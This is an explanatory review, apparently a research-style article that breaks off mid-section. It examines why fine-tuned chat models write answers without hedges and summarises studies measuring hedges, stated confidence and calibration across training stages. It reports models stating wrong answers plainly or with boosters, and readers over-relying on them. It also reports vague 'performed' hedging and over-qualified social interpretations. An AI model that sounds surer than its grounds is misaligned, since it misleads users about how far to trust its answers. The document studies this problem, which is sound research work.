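# Why fine-tuned language models write confidently and without hedges

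## Hedges, plain statements and how a chat model is trained

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini begin as general predictors. Developers then fine-tune them to answer requests by training them further on a smaller, more selective body of material. The finished models usually state their answers without hedging, even when they are wrong. Researchers have blamed this on nearly every part of the process: the text the models first learn from, the example answers they learn from later, the people who rate answers, the rewards for correct answers, and the settings under which a finished model runs.

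Linguists use the term epistemic markers for phrases that show how sure a speaker is. Hedges are phrases of doubt, boosters are phrases of certainty, and a plain statement has neither. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) give three answers to a question about the capital of Mauritania. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement, "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" has a booster, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" has hedges. Zhou and colleagues call hedges "weakeners" and boosters "strengtheners". Some phrases fall between the two classes, and the people in their experiments disagreed about whether to rely on them. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and models talk about uncertainty, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out that people also hedge to be polite rather than to express doubt, as in "You might have misunderstood this paragraph",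 and do it more when they address a boss or a teacher.

Assertiveness, or how confident a text sounds to readers overall, depends only partly on markers such as hedges and boosters. Readers tend to take plain statements as confident, so a passage can score high on assertiveness without any boosters. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) measures assertiveness with a purpose-built model that was checked against human ratings.

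A model can answer plainly without being overconfident. If it knew every capital, it could say that Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania, and answer every similar question, without needing a hedge. An answer is overconfident when it sounds surer than the model has grounds to be. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) score how closely the certainty of a model's wording matches its confidence. For each claim in a response, they estimate its decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. They then ask the model the same question 20 more times and measure its confidence in the claim as the share of new answers that do not contradict it. The faithfulness of the response is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence.

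Suppose 8 of the 20 new answers name some other city. Confidence is then 0.6. A plain statement has a decisiveness of 1 if readers take it at face value, so it leaves a gap of 0.4. "I think it's Nouakchott" closes the gap if readers take "I think" to mean roughly 60%. If all 20 answers agree, the plain statement leaves no gap, but the same hedge creates one. The score therefore penalises needless hedges as well as missing ones. It does not penalise a model that flatly states the same wrong answer every time. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

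A model that seldom hedges does not necessarily use boosters often, and neither habit means that its numerical confidence exceeds its accuracy. Each of these similar-sounding findings therefore needs separate evidence.

### Three ways to measure confidence

The most direct method is to look for markers in what a model writes. Zhou and colleagues read model outputs, wrote pattern-matching rules for the phrases they found, and revised the rules over six rounds until hand checks showed over 90% accuracy. They ended with 76 boosters and 105 hedges. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) scores explanations of moral verdicts by subtracting the number of doubt words, such as "perhaps", from the number of confidence words, such as "clearly", per 100 words. A 200-word explanation with one "clearly" and three "perhaps" scores −1. The score is useful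 for comparing tone, but it cannot count plain statements, because a text with no markers and a text with as many boosters as hedges both score zero.

Word lists miss unusual phrasing, so other researchers have a second language model rate how uncertain the text sounds. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this for 80 models and ran into a problem. Small models often failed to follow the instructions or left out any cue of uncertainty, and the second model tended to rate those responses as highly uncertain. Many of those responses were also wrong, so the small models appeared to signal their errors well when they had only failed to follow the format.

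Stated confidence is a number or label that a model gives in response to a prompt asking how sure it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) asked for percentages and, separately, for one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high", which it mapped to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

Token-probability confidence comes from the model's arithmetic and needs no words about confidence at all. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. On a multiple-choice question a researcher can read off the probability of the letter chosen. For a longer answer the usual figure is the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

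$$\bar p = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

so that long answers do not look doubtful merely because they are long. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 give about 0.74. The weakness of the figure is that it mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing: "Paris" and "It's Paris" compete for probability although they agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, avoid this by sampling many answers, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of the largest group, which is close to the resampling that Yona, Aharoni and Geva use.

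*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, an early paper on the subject, separated verbal from token-based probability in 2022. The distinction matters because training can change one without changing the other. A token probability is part of the calculation that produces an answer, while a stated number or a "perhaps" is text that the model generates like any other. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) gives the best-known example. It confirmed on Llama 2 70B that tuning on human feedback can make token probabilities a worse guide to accuracy. Yet in several closed models tuned that way, the stated confidence was a better guide than the token probabilities. The result for Llama's chat version was mixed.

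Findings can conflict even when the measurements have the same name. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the token probabilities of Qwen3 models much less reliable, while Tao and colleagues found that it improved Qwen3 on all three measurements. The first team read the probabilities of four answer letters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The second used a harder exam, had the models reason briefly first, and averaged over the whole response. Those differences may well explain the conflict, and they are a reason to check exactly what was measured before accepting any claim about "confidence". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 recent models and found that the confidence behind a given uncertainty marker shifted from one task to another, so a count of hedges cannot simply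 stand in for a probability.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the claims it holds at 70% confidence, 70% are right. The standard summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, often ten of them, and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

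where $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Take ten answers in two bins. Six have a confidence of 0.9, and three of those are right, so accuracy is 0.5 and the gap is 0.4. The other four have a confidence of 0.6, and two are right, a gap of 0.1. Weighting each gap by the size of its bin gives

$$\mathrm{ECE}=0.6\times 0.4+0.4\times 0.1=0.28.$$

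On average, confidence is 28 percentage points away from accuracy. Both gaps here come from overconfidence, but the formula drops the sign, so an underconfident model can get the same 0.28.

A low ECE can also be uninformative. Five of those ten answers were right, so a model that gave each one 50% confidence would have an ECE of zero without indicating which five to trust. Yona, Geva and Matias make the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6. They say such a model lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Likewise, if a chat model put "I think" before everything, readers couldn't use the phrase to tell which statements were less certain.

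Applying ECE to hedges requires converting them to probabilities first, but a hedge has no fixed value. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore assigns each hedging phrase a distribution of perceived confidence. Ulmer and colleagues avoid the conversion by using Yule's Y, a statistic that equals 1 when boosters appear only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, and −1 when the pattern is reversed. However, it excludes plain statements, which make up most of what chat models produce.

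### From raw text to a chat model

Most companies do not publish how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a training pipeline whose datasets and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) are all public.

In **pretraining**, the first stage, the model reads up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text, and predicts the next token at each position. The penalty for each prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the model to make these penalties smaller. After shorter stages on selected material and long documents, the result is a base model. It learns to hedge as often as the text it was trained on contains hedges. If "I think" is common in forum posts and rare in encyclopedias,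 a base model will hedge in a text that looks like a forum thread and write flatly in one that looks like a reference work.

The same penalty tends to produce calibrated probabilities, and Nakkiran and colleagues explain why. Suppose a model puts 70% on its favoured answers but only 60% of them are right. Lowering those probabilities would reduce the penalty, so long training should correct them. They proved one step of this argument and have partial proofs of the others. In their experiments, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, while fine-tuned models were not reliably so. But a calibrated model doesn't necessarily write hedges. A base model asked for the capital of Mauritania might give Nouakchott 60% and other cities 40%, yet it can still write a plain statement every time, because its doubt is in the spread of answers it might have given and the reader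 sees only one of them.

**Instruction tuning**, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, applies the same penalty to example requests and answers. The model learns the manner of the answers along with their content, so it can learn to hedge or to state things flatly, depending on the examples. Those examples often come from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the conversational version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.2 million examples, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources, so it was trained partly to imitate how OpenAI's older models hedge. Yona, Geva and Matias see a deeper difficulty in using fixed examples, because what a model knows differs from model to model and changes during training. An example that reads "I don't know" teaches a needless hedge to a model that does know, and a confident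 example about an obscure fact teaches a model that doesn't know it to sound certain.

**Preference tuning** trains a model on comparisons between answers rather than on examples to imitate. Raters see two answers to a request and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the chat model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Either method can remove hedges if raters prefer unhedged answers, even slightly and without noticing, or add hedges if raters reward candour about doubt. Raters can also be models. A GPT model judged some of the pairs for Olmo 3's conversational version, and Ettinger and colleagues also selected pairs to encourage concise answers. Because hedges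 add words, a preference for brevity could remove some that nobody meant to discourage.

**Reinforcement learning on checkable answers** is the last stage of the Olmo 3 recipe. The model attempts mathematics, code and similar tasks, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. When the program checks only the final answer, "maybe 42" and "42" get the same reward, so the reward doesn't directly encourage or discourage hedging. But "I don't know" gets no reward, while a guess sometimes does. A developer could change this by also rewarding accurate statements of confidence. According to research reviewed in *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency as a training goal, stated confidence can become less reliable at this stage without such a reward.

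**Decoding**, the procedure that turns probabilities into text, involves no training but can still keep a hedge out of the output. If a model would open with "I think" 30% of the time and with a plain statement 70% of the time, a program that always picks the most likely token will never produce the hedge. Temperature controls how strongly decoding favours the most likely tokens, with lower settings favouring them more. The output at this stage also depends on standing instructions that developers place before the conversation, and on a chat template, the markup that labels each passage as the user's or the assistant's and so indicates whose turn the model is writing.

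### What would show a cause

With this many stages, comparing a base model with the chat model built from it shows that training made a difference, but not which stage was responsible. Checkpoints from each stage help identify it. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three open base models that have them: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. The order of stages usefully differs, since Apertus goes through reinforcement learning before DPO and OLMo goes through it after. One branch of OLMo 3, called RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so example answers in the SFT stage can't have caused a change that appears there.

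It could still come from example answers seen earlier in training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of base training, so the OLMo 3 base model has already trained on chat-like examples. Each stage also combines data, an objective and settings. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which compares OLMo 2 checkpoints on a different question, calls its contrasts observational for this reason. They show the stage at which a change appears, but they don't isolate the effect of the training objective.

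Karouzos and colleagues compared two branches of OLMo 3 that pass through the same sequence of training methods with different data. They measured the variety of the models' answers, not hedging. After SFT, the reasoning branch had lost 62% of the base model's variety and the conversational branch 38%, so the method alone cannot explain the loss. Variety did not return when they suppressed the reasoning text, which suggests that the loss lies in the model's weights (its learned parameters) rather than in the output format. However, the two branches are not cleanly parallel, because the conversational branch started its SFT from the reasoning branch's checkpoint.

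Stronger evidence comes from an intervention, in which researchers train two copies of a model from the same starting point and change only one ingredient. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the DPO objective for Mistral-7B, limiting how far training could push the preferred answer above the rejected one. Wrong answers with a token-probability confidence of 0.95 or more fell by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary DPO. This is causal evidence about probabilities. To get the equivalent for hedges, researchers could train the two copies on example answers that are identical except for the hedges, then count the hedges in what each copy writes. A control also helps. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of the word "Wait" in reasoning models, inserts the word at every checkpoint and compares its effect with that of a neutral filler.

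The count should also include unprompted hedges, because those are what an ordinary user would see. Liu and Cohan prompted models to use a marker when uncertain, and Tao and colleagues prompted them to express uncertainty. Such prompts test whether a model can hedge on request. They also bias comparisons between training stages, since a fine-tuned model may hedge more simply because it follows instructions better. Base models often need a few sample questions and answers before they will answer at all, and if the samples contain no hedges, the base model will probably copy that style.

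Comparisons of hedging before and after tuning also need to account for changes in accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but the tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested were less accurate than their base versions. A model that is right more often should hedge less, so a drop in hedging is a fault only in answers that are wrong or that the model would change if asked again.

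## How often models hedge, and whether the hedges match their errors

Between June and November 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on 284 questions from the MMLU exam: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and three versions of Claude. They asked each model every question with 49 different prompts at a temperature of 0.3, for a total of 125,244 queries. One prompt was the basic exam template, eight asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 40 asked the model to express certainty or doubt, for example "Please answer the question and provide your certainty level".

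With the basic template, almost every answer was a plain statement. Zhou and colleagues give the share with any marker as 5% in their text but 0% in their results table. Either figure is less surprising for exam questions, where "(A)" is a complete answer and leaves little room for a hedge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share to 16%, and asking for markers raised it to about 65%.

On average, 20% of answers contained boosters (expressions of certainty) and 14% contained hedges. Six of the nine models used significantly more boosters than hedges, whereas base models in the same study favoured hedges. Answers with boosters were wrong 47% of the time and hedged answers 68% of the time, compared with 75% for blind guesses, so the markers carried some information. But someone who reads "I'm 100% certain" will expect the answer to be right much more often than 53% of the time.

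None of these models is current, and the percentages are best read as history.

### How readers take a plain statement

The second half of the study is less dated because it concerns people. Zhou and colleagues set up a game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. Participants saw a hard question, such as the capital of Palau, and only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. Most participants were unlikely to know the answer and couldn't see Marvin's, so their choice depended mostly on the wording. Each of 25 participants judged 106 replies. They relied on 89% of replies with boosters, 86% of plain statements and 10% of replies with hedges.

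These readers trusted "It's Ngerulmud" nearly as much as "I'm certain it's Ngerulmud". Counting only boosters such as "I'm certain" therefore understates how confident chat models sound. The result also supports the faithfulness score's assumption that readers take a plain statement at face value.

Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether Marvin had been right. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. For the first group, boosters always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. These players learned this pattern in about 20 rounds and made the right choice 97% of the time overall. The second group saw five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds. Marvin's wording was reliable for the remaining 30, but the players' accuracy in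 those rounds was only 86%. The third group instead saw five right answers with hedges during the first 20 rounds, and its accuracy in the remaining 30 was 98%.

Misplaced boosters did more lasting harm than misplaced hedges, at least in this game. The groups were small, and everyone lived in the United States. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who were not trying, which probably makes the learning look cleaner than it was.

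### Newer models

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) counted the hedges that five open-weight models produced without being asked to hedge. The models, queried in May 2026, were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Each model answered 142 factual questions in free text, in two versions each, one complete and one missing a key piece of information. Two raters labelled the wording of each answer.

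The models did not hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers. This share was highest for Nemotron 3 Super (82.5%) and lowest for Gemma 4 (60.8%), compared with 80.9% for its predecessor, Gemma 3. Only 2.1% of wrong answers contained boosters, which are words that stress certainty, so most errors were stated plainly, without hedging or emphasis.

Hedges appeared more often in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%). Those figures imply that about 17% of all attempted answers had a hedge. Sadi and colleagues measured how well the wording separated wrong answers from right ones using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly picked wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly picked right one, with ties counting as half. The wording scored 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. Most pairs are ties because most answers, right or wrong, have no hedge.

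The missing-information questions are a harsher test. One full question asked which tribe Geronimo led, and the shortened version asked only "Of which tribe was this chief?", which nobody could answer without more context. The models asked for clarification on about a third of the shortened questions and answered the rest, getting 52% of those wrong. They mentioned the missing context, or said whom they had assumed the question was about, in 5.7% of those answers. The models hedged in 27.3% of their wrong answers to the shortened questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the full ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

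Several details of the design affect the exact numbers. The standing instruction told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and asking for brevity may remove hedges. The raters put plain statements in the same class as answers containing "likely" or "generally", so the 75.3% includes some mildly hedged answers. They also agreed only moderately at first, then reread the definitions and scored the wording again. The temperature was 0, which can hide hedges a model would sometimes produce.

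Temperature can't be the whole explanation. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets at a temperature of 1.0. When not asked to express uncertainty, the models often used no hedges, and the average decisiveness of their wording was close to 1 even when their confidence was very low.

Results are similar for specialist questions. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on the physics of magnetic resonance imaging and the operation of scanners, includes 5,460 free-text answers from four models. Hedging in these answers predicted errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for every model.

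It is harder to say whether models now hedge more than in 2023. The 17% hedging rate from 2026 is well above the 5% or less that Zhou and colleagues found, but the 2026 questions called for free-text answers, which give a model more room to hedge than the lettered options in the earlier study. Hedges were only weakly linked to errors in both formats.

### Other languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) repeated the marker study in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answered the same 7,494 exam questions in each language. Every prompt included ten example answers, five certain and five uncertain, so the study shows which markers the models choose when they have to use one, but not how often they hedge without being prompted to.

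When GPT-4o used a strong booster (a phrase expressing high confidence), it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Its overall error rates were higher, at 19% and 24%, so strong boosters were a sign of somewhat greater accuracy in both languages. The difference in overall rates also means that part of the gap between the languages comes from knowledge rather than wording. For the two Llama models, Rathi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between answers with strong, moderate and weak markers of confidence.

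The choice of marker depended heavily on the language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's markers were hedges, while in English about 4% were hedges and 96% were moderate or strong. Its accuracy was 77% in Japanese and 81% in English, a difference too small to justify so much more hedging in Japanese. The pattern fits what linguists report about human speakers, who hedge more in Japanese and use more boosters in German and Mandarin. The wording here seems to follow the conventions of each language much more than what the model knows. The prompts may have strengthened the effect, because speakers of each language had supplied the example phrases.

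More frequent hedges didn't make Japanese readers more cautious, since readers discount hedges where they are routine. In a version of the Marvin game for bilingual speakers, the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English.

### Where models hedge heavily

Short factual questions are a good place to look for missing hedges because each answer is right or wrong. Models of the same generation hedge often in other kinds of writing.

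*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares 75 argumentative essays by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 75 by human experts and 75 by other human writers. It distinguishes two kinds of hedging marker. "Genuine" markers, such as "some studies suggest" or "may", tie a claim to evidence or to a degree of likelihood. "Performed" markers sound doubtful without specifying what is doubtful or why. The model essays had 0.24 genuine markers per sentence, compared with 0.28 for the experts and 0.18 for the other writers. The model essays also had 0.11 performed markers per sentence, twice the rate of either human group.

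With the two kinds added together, the models used about 0.36 markers per sentence and the experts about 0.34. By this count the models were about as cautious as the experts, although much of their caution was the vaguer kind. The models also left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 3% for experts and 8% for the other writers.

The models were prompted to take a position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", so these numbers don't describe their default behaviour. A language model could also do the annotation, and Bakhshi did not systematically check the labels against human coders. The genuine class includes "must" as well as "might", so it doesn't count only hedges. The essays do show that current models can fill a long text with signs of doubt when the task calls for them.

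*Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), which tests ChatGPT on short stories about social life, cites earlier studies in which models often gave cautious or vague interpretations of social situations and qualified them with doubts. An autistic person who wants to practise reading a social situation gets little help from a list of every possible interpretation.

Warnings in medical and safety advice differ from hedges. Sadi and colleagues asked their five models 50 harmless safety questions, such as "Why should you never mix bleach and ammonia?" A caveat in the answer to that question warns the user of a danger without expressing doubt about the chemistry. The models kept their safety caveats when the user claimed to be a physician, which suggests a standing habit of caution. An answer can include many such warnings and still state a wrong dose without hedging.

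Models don't reliably give more information about uncertainty when the stakes are higher, either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, cites a finding by Jackson and colleagues (2025) that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Readers most need to know how likely the bad outcome is in those situations.

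The same model can hedge too much on some claims and too little on others. Hedging more often overall would help with factual errors stated without hedges only if the extra hedges were added to doubtful claims.

### Do the words follow the model's own confidence?

A model that gives a wrong answer without hedging may simply be mistaken and repeat that answer every time, or it may be uncertain between several answers and state one without showing the uncertainty. Sadi and colleagues planned to ask their questions repeatedly, which would have helped to separate the two cases, but they did not run that part of the study.

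Yona and colleagues resampled answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on two sets of factual questions. Under the standard prompt, which asked for one sentence at most, none of the five models hedged. Yet on PopQA, a set with many questions about obscure people and things, even the most consistent model had an average confidence of only about 0.8, meaning that about one in five of its new answers contradicted the answer it had first given without a hedge.

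Their summary score is the average faithfulness of an answer, computed separately in ten bands of confidence and then averaged with equal weight, so that a model gains nothing from being sure more often. If a model writes only plain statements, its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence $c$. Its score is then

$$\int_0^1 c\,dc = 0.5.$$

Under the standard prompt, all five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra to 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, and GPT-4 reached 0.63 with worked examples. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models and got similar results. The models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 without a request for uncertainty, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best simple request for each dataset.

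It is tempting to conclude that the models know when to hedge and only need to be asked. The score is easy to raise in another way, however. Suppose a model gave every answer with a phrase that readers take to mean fifty-fifty. Its score would be

$$1-\int_0^1 |0.5-c|\,dc = 0.75,$$

which is higher than any result in the previous paragraph, although the phrase would carry no information. A modest rise under prompting could thus come from more hedging everywhere.

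The correlation between wording and confidence is a better test of whether models hedge when their confidence is low, and it is weak. Yona and colleagues found that prompted models hedged some answers despite high confidence and stated others decisively despite low confidence. Liu and colleagues compared average decisiveness with average confidence across datasets. For their 14 fine-tuned models, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.40, and only one was statistically significant.

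The same team also wrote "metacognitive" prompts, which direct a model to reflect on its confidence before expressing it. These improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to the originals 83% of the time. Liu and Cohan later tried such a prompt on four models and found that the confidence levels associated with different markers became more alike, as one would expect if the prompts worked partly by making models more cautious in general.

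In longer answers, too, a model's assertiveness is only loosely connected to its certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true and explain each verdict. The assertiveness of the explanations had a correlation of 0.3 with the model's certainty, measured as a score that the model stated and the researchers then adjusted against known answers.

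The researchers also had 467 people rate explanations for assertiveness, and the correlation between certainty and these ratings fell to about 0.15. This is partly because the survey included explanations that the researchers had deliberately made more or less assertive, which changed the tone but not the certainty score. The 0.3 correlation is the fairer estimate of what the model does by itself.

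### Private meanings for hedges

All of these comparisons rely on the meaning a human reader would give the hedges. But a model might consistently use "perhaps" for, say, claims to which it assigns a probability of 80%. Its hedges would then be informative to anyone who learned how it used them, as the players in the Marvin game learned their code.

Liu and Cohan tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told each model to use a marker such as "I think" when uncertain. They then estimated the model's confidence in each sentence by resampling and averaged the results for each marker. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, its value is 0.8. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

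A marker's value was fairly stable within a single dataset, where it predicted the confidence of new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

The larger problem was that the markers stood for similar levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan measured the spread by dividing the standard deviation by the mean, which gave 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the mean confidence were 0.8, the standard deviations would be about 0.13 and 0.06. Yet the confidence of individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1, so even a reader who knew exactly what each marker stood for would learn little from whether a model wrote "perhaps" or "probably".

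For most models, markers that ranked high on one dataset also ranked high on others, with correlations of about 0.7 or more, but much of that agreement came from the unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left these out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not drop for a much smaller Qwen3 model.

Models have some usable information about which of their claims are doubtful. When asked, they can partly separate claims that deserve a hedge from claims that don't, though they are much worse at choosing which hedge to use. Unless asked, they seldom use even the first distinction. Neither a lack of information about doubt nor a failure to express it is enough on its own to explain how they hedge.

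### A circuit for high stated confidence

Experiments on a model's internals can test whether its stated confidence is separate from the knowledge it is supposed to describe. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, that raise their stated confidence. Each model answered a factual question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

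Before a model produces a token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every candidate. The researchers took the average logit $z$ for a set $H$ of high numbers (70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99) and subtracted the average for a set $L$ of low ones (0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30):

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{c\in H} z_c-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{c\in L} z_c$$

If a number takes several tokens, $z_c$ is the logit of its first token. A large gap means the model tends to report high confidence.

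Zhao and colleagues next took questions the model had got wrong and replaced its answer in the transcript with the correct one, changing nothing else. The gap grew in some cases, hardly changed in others, and shrank sharply in others. Where it shrank sharply, the model was inclined to report less confidence in the correct answer than in its own wrong one. They used these cases to find the circuit, by estimating how much each internal connection contributed to the difference between the two transcripts.

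A small part of the network accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen, the 3,000 most important connections were under 0.6% of the total. In both models, keeping only the top 2,000 to 3,000 was enough to preserve 70% of the effect, and the share levelled off above 85% as the researchers kept more. Removing the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap. The most important components were in the middle and later layers, and at least eight of the top ten were the same from one dataset to another.

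The researchers then intervened on ten components while the model was choosing its confidence number. They estimated the direction in which the components' activity differed between the wrong and the corrected transcripts, and subtracted a fraction of it from that activity. On PopQA, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. The best reductions on MMLU were smaller, about 33% and 57%.

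This is causal evidence that a small set of components raises the confidence scores these models output. Zhao and colleagues also found that this circuit responds to the model's chosen answer, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct, and that it differs from the longer pathway the model uses to retrieve facts. If so, a model could contain information about its own reliability that barely affects the confidence scores it outputs.

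If a model is usually wrong and always reports high confidence, lowering all its confidence scores will greatly reduce its calibration error. The improved calibration therefore shows that the intervention can change how much confidence the model states, but it doesn't establish that the model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The experiment also did not involve hedges. A model may use different components to give a number on request than to write "I think" unprompted in the middle of an answer. Both models were already instruction-tuned, and Zhao and colleagues did not trace the circuit in the base versions, so it could have formed in pretraining or at any later stage.

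## The training stage at which hedging falls

Comparisons of checkpoints suggest that different kinds of confidence increase at different stages of training. Token probabilities usually become more extreme after a model trains on example answers, and stated confidence rises with preference tuning. There is much less evidence about hedges themselves, and the two most directly relevant studies seem to disagree.

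Zhou and colleagues gave their exam questions to three older OpenAI models: davinci, a base model; text-davinci-002, which they class as instruction-tuned; and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges than boosters, and the RLHF models did the reverse. Zhou and colleagues concluded that RLHF introduces the preference for boosters.

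That argument rests mostly on the step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, the only one that seems to add RLHF alone. But OpenAI never published the full training recipes, and the three models differ in more than one stage of training. Comparing Llama 2's base and chat versions can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the chat versions also had instruction tuning. The smallest chat version, with 7 billion parameters, still used more hedges than boosters, so RLHF does not always reverse the balance.

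This result is also limited as evidence that hedging falls. Most of the prompts asked the models to express certainty or doubt, so the comparison shows which markers a model picks on request. It also measures the balance between hedges and boosters. Suppose a base model puts hedges in 10% of its answers and boosters in 5%, and the tuned model puts hedges in 15% and boosters in 25%. The balance has reversed even though the tuned model hedges more often.

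Something like this may have happened with Llama 2. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted the hedge words in answers from its base and chat versions, without prompting either to hedge. Their questions came from SelfAware, a dataset that pairs unanswerable questions, such as which colour of iPhone Einstein preferred, with similar answerable ones. The chat version hedged slightly more than the base version. It used 1.92 hedge words per answer, compared with 1.75, when the models got an answerable question wrong, and 4.79, compared with 4.41, on unanswerable questions.

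The chat model used only about 9% or 10% more hedge words, but Tomani and colleagues did not adjust the counts for length, and chat models tend to write longer answers. If the chat model's answers were more than a tenth longer, it used fewer hedges per word. The safest reading is that hedging changed little.

In the same comparison, predictive entropy fell from 10.3 to 4.6 on the wrongly answered questions. This measures how improbable a model's sampled answers are under its own probabilities. A chat model can therefore assign much higher probability to its answers than its base version does, while using about as many hedge words. A count of hedge words separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.75 for the chat version and 0.69 for the base version. The count barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.53 on ordinary question sets.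 The chat model seems to have hedged much more reliably when a question was odd than when its own knowledge was poor.

### Stated confidence before and after tuning

The evidence is clearer for stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two instruction-tuned models before and after a further training stage. For Llama 3 8B, that stage was PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. For Tülu 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it was DPO. Each version answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10.

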